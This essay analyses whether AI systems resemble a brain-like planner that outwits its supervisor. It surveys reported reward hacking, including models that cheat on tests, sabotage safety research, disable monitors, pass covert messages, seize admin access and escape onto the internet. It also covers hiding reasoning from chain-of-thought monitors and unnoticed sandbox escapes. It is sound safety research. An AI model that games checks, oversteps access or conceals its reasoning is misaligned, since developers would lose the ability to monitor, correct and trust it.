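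Contraception defeats the evolutionary purpose of the brain's inborn rules more than it defeats the supervisor. The rules reward sex, and a couple who use contraception still satisfy them, so no part of the brain has to mislead another. But this would not reassure an AI developer much, because the developer's position is closer to evolution's than to the supervisor's. An AI that satisfied every rule in its reward function while defeating their purpose would still have failed.

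Self-denial is the hardest case to interpret. A hunger striker resists hunger, one of the supervisor's strongest signals, for weeks. This could mean that the planner has escaped the supervisor's control. But on Byrnes's account every desire comes from some inborn drive, so the striker may be following pride, loyalty or a sense of justice. In that case, one part of the supervisor has outweighed another. This explanation is plausible, but it can fit almost any behaviour. If fasting and overeating both count as the supervisor successfully steering the planner, it is hard to imagine what would count as a failure.

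The most telling evidence that a planner can escape its supervisor would be a person who satisfied a drive by thought alone and stopped doing what the drive was for. There is little sign of this in ordinary life. People very often fail to do what the process that produced them "meant" them to do, but that is a separate question. Byrnes wrote in 2020 that humans and animals are not strong evidence either way, and that still seems right.

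### Planners beyond the human range

The brain provides even weaker evidence about a planner far more capable than the human brain's. Marblestone himself warns that a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might still not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

In the brain, the planner (the cortex) and its supervisor evolved together, so selection could adjust the supervisor's inborn rules as the cortex grew. Comparisons between frogs and humans are therefore comparisons between pairs of modules that had time to adapt to each other. They don't show what happens when a planner becomes a hundred times more capable under the same supervisor. An AI developer could create that situation by training a larger planner with an unchanged reward function.

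A human planner also has very poor access to its own machinery. MacInnes's participants needed a scanner to tell whether they had activated a region in their own brains. People can't read their own neurons, test a change on a copy of themselves, or rewrite the circuit that makes them hungry. An AI that runs as software might be able to do the equivalent of all three unless its designers prevented it.

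Human culture gives some idea of what a stronger planner could do. In a few thousand years, while the brain's inborn rules hardly changed, people working together have produced distilled spirits, heroin, reliable contraception and drugs that suppress appetite. Each gives people more control over what the supervising parts of their brains sense or reward. The commenter fairly objects that these inventions took many people, and much of the effort went into selling them to others. But a sufficiently capable AI could do the work of many people, so the objection offers little reassurance about such an AI.

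## Do today's AI systems have this structure, and do they behave this way?

Language models provide more direct evidence about artificial planners than the brain does. But they fit the hypothesis only partly, because developers don't supervise them the way Byrnes thinks the brain supervises itself.

### How developers supervise a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a grader scoring its attempts at tasks. The grader may be a reward model or a set of tests for a computer program. Suppose the model writes eight versions of a program and three pass the tests. Training strengthens whatever produced those three, even if one passed only because the tests were carelessly written.

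The grader usually runs only during training and mostly evaluates finished answers. Once the model is in use, a different program often monitors it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers typically have one advanced AI review another's actions and chain of thought (the text in which it reasons). The table compares these arrangements with Byrnes's account of the brain and with a design by Yann LeCun.

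| | When it acts | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in Byrnes's account | With every thought | Scores for the thought, and its own senses | Rewards the planner and corrects the assessors |
| Grader of a language model | During training | Mainly finished answers | Gives scores that training uses to change the model |
| Monitor of a language model | While the model works | Actions, written reasoning or both | Raises an alarm or blocks an action |
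| Cost module in LeCun's design | While the planner plans | Predicted states of the world | Gives each state a cost, which the planner tries to keep low |

The grader shapes a language model's goals during training but doesn't run when people use the model. A monitor can stop an action but usually doesn't change the model's goals. Because the model receives no reward while in use, it can benefit from a false reward signal only in training, although the habits that signal creates may last. Concealment can matter both in training and in use.

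### LeCun's planner and its fixed costs

The design LeCun described in a 2022 position paper is closer to the hypothesis. Wollowski (2024) summarises that paper under the same title, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun wants machines that act on built-in objectives rather than external rewards.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a breach of a built-in rule. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs, much as a value function predicts reward.

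In a set of slides, LeCun (2022) showed how planning works. The planner proposes a series of actions, *a*₀, *a*₁, …. Its world model predicts each state from the previous state and action, *s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the planner searches for the series with the lowest total cost, Σ*C*(*s*ₜ). Suppose a robot can cross a kitchen by a short route with costs of 0, 5 and 0, because the middle step brushes a hot stove, or by a longer route with costs of 1, 1, 1 and 1. The totals are 5 and 4, so the robot takes the longer route without having to burn itself first.

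This foresight also exposes the cost module's errors to the planner. Every cost in the design is differentiable, so the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost. The image generator in a generative adversarial network uses the same kind of calculation to learn from the network that scores its images. If the cost module assigns a cost of 1 to a real success but mistakenly assigns 0.1 to a strange scene, the planner's calculation can lead it towards the strange scene.

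Byrnes argued in 2023 that this design might produce the kind, controllable AI that LeCun hopes for, but only if someone first solves the hard technical problem of specifying the intrinsic costs. A cost for bumping into walls is fairly easy to specify, but one for being unkind is much harder. Developers might train a model in advance to score how kind or helpful behaviour is, then freeze it inside the cost module while the planner continues to learn.

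A reader replied that Byrnes had some details wrong, because the intrinsic cost takes its input from the world model's internal variables, not from raw sensory data. Byrnes answered that those variables change as the world model learns, while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed. A pattern that represents a person in pain when developers install the module might represent something else a year later. It is similarly difficult for genes to specify which neurons represent "debt". Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might answer Byrnes's objections.

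LeCun expects alignment to be manageable and easier than many people claim, though he says this is speculation until there is a design for human-level AI. He sees AI safety as an engineering problem like aircraft safety, and argues that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. He is probably right about that, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on such a drive, because a planner that only tries to keep its costs low can still exploit the module that computes them. The comparison with aircraft is more persuasive, if errors show up in tests while engineers can still correct them.

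LeCun's paper is a proposal for a machine, so the evidence about behaviour has to come from language models.

### Rewards that models haven't earned

Several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, recounts OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and that model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI spread the habit by training new models on some of their answers. This exploitation was accidental and could have happened without any model knowing that the reward model existed.

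Other cases look more deliberate. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a task on which a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the model cheated in 95 per cent. Rogero also quotes OpenAI's models deciding, in reasoning they wrote during training, to pass a test without doing the work. A model that writes this has at least some idea of what the test measures and what its designer wanted.

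These findings support the claim about false reward signals, since the models earned rewards meant for work they hadn't done. But the graders were outside the model and often careless. The findings show that a planner can learn a weak supervisor's errors, but not that it could mislead assessors that read its thoughts, because an ordinary grader has no such assessors.

**Cheating led to other misconduct.** In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat in production training affects a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a supervisor that checked only conversations would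 have missed what remained.

In this study, a model that got into the habit of earning false rewards also began to interfere with oversight. Of these findings, the sabotage of safety research comes closest to the claim that a planner protects its goals, although a model could sabotage research without considering its own future training.

One of the more successful remedies, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model may still cheat and earn the same reward, but its instructions now allow this, and the cheating leads to less misconduct elsewhere. Researchers don't understand well why this works. It fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, since "I am allowed to do this" is a safer thought to strengthen than "I can get away with this". But researchers have found gaps in the method, and the Anthropic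 team recommends it only alongside other defences.

**Rejecting a cheat may not stop it.** *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents, which ran on six advanced models and could see their teammates' work. Some agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when there was no earlier work to copy, 33 per cent of them cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

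An AI reviewer's rejection only partly prevented cheating, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after reading that the reviewer had rejected the cheat. The cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. The agents weren't retrained, so the experiments don't test how well training with a reward corrects cheating. They do suggest that catching a cheat once isn't enough if other agents have already seen it.

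**OpenAI's models cheated unnoticed during training.** Rogero reports that they exploited one of the company's internal software systems for over two months in 2026. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrative control. OpenAI did not know about this until the system crashed in early July. The company then removed the access, fixed the faults and continued training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests.

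For those two months, training was strengthening behaviour that the people in charge didn't know about. That is close to what the hypothesis predicts about results the supervisor can't sense. It is weaker evidence of deliberate concealment, because OpenAI could have missed the activity without any model trying to hide it.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations, but the stronger models didn't stand out. They should have cheated more if the claim about relative scale applied simply to graders. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that on cybersecurity tasks GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. With 475 runs for each model, differences of two or three points could easily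 be chance. CyberScoop says the researchers found no relation between capability and cheating, and suspect that training methods are responsible.

Other tests have produced conflicting results. Rogero's survey lists a study by the coding company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally cheated more on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except among Anthropic's Claude models, but they cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench.

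The differences between developers can be much larger. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, and that the seven models with the lowest rates were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

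So a capable model doesn't necessarily cheat often, and how a developer trains it probably matters more than capability alone. But Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than a false reward signal. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did free the space, but this counted as cheating because of the harm it caused in the process.

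Low cheating rates on ordinary tasks may also be falsely reassuring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while a model can still find an honest solution. If so, cheating could return whenever developers give a better model harder work.

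A modestly better check by the supervisor can also make a large difference, as larger reward models did in the scaling studies. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent in relative terms, without reducing success on the tasks. These figures imply that the rate fell from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

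There is clearer evidence that cheating is becoming more sophisticated. In one example from Rogero's survey, an early program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Recent agents take many steps to reach an answer and often look for another route if developers block the first. More sophisticated cheating also makes the rates harder to interpret, because researchers can count only the cheating they detect. A stronger model with a lower rate may be more honest, or it may cheat in ways that the test misses.

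### Reasoning that goes unwritten

In the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an AI monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. They conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning on hard problems. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives AISI's figures for mathematics. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. A model like this could therefore do much more reasoning than earlier models without leaving anything for a chain-of-thought monitor to read.

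Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing. Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to predict text during pretraining, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability.

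This supports the claim about relative scale in one respect, since a better planner can do more thinking that a monitor can't read. But that doesn't require a wish to hide anything, just as someone who gets good at mental arithmetic writes down fewer sums because they no longer need the paper. The model need not have learned to think silently because a monitor was watching, since lower perplexity comes from learning to predict text.

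Control over written reasoning would be more worrying, because a model could use it to leave out particular thoughts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of such control as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, although they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. They call both kinds of measurement imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

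AISI tested this control only by explicitly telling models what to omit, and 凤凰网 notes that the report gives no figures for how often models use it in practice. The tests therefore show that models have an ability they would need to conceal something, but they don't show that models do conceal things.

AISI also had models try to leave simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent of its attempts, so the rate hasn't risen steadily. The 45 per cent figure leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos refused,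 so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every attempt that needed the most complicated actions. The researchers had asked for the bad behaviour, as in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran.

Training might reverse some of the decline in monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for written reasoning that carried more information about their answers. This improved monitoring in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so it avoids teaching the models to satisfy one. Rogero cites earlier work in which developers included a monitor's verdict in training, and the models sometimes disguised their reasoning while continuing to cheat. This is stronger evidence of concealment than models doing arithmetic without writing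 it down, because the supervision itself created the pressure to hide.

### Translating a model's activity into text

With a chain of thought, the planner writes its own report, as it does in Byrnes's 2020 theory. AI developers are now also trying methods closer to his later work, in which assessors read the planner's activity directly.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first turns a pattern of activity inside the model into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt pattern won't match the original, and training corrects both copies. Because the rebuilt pattern is compared with the original, nobody has to know in advance what the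 pattern means.

The researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They confirmed these findings with other methods. Such a belief could matter for the claim that a planner protects its goals, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it and so avoid correction. But a model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and it may leave the thought unwritten because the task doesn't call for it.

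The tool shares a weakness with Byrnes's assessors. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the pattern, not for being true or clear to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, but a description could still omit a plan that makes up only a small part of the pattern.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic considers such tools urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that depend on the written text may miss more. Anthropic now uses monitors supported by tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough yet to be a primary defence.
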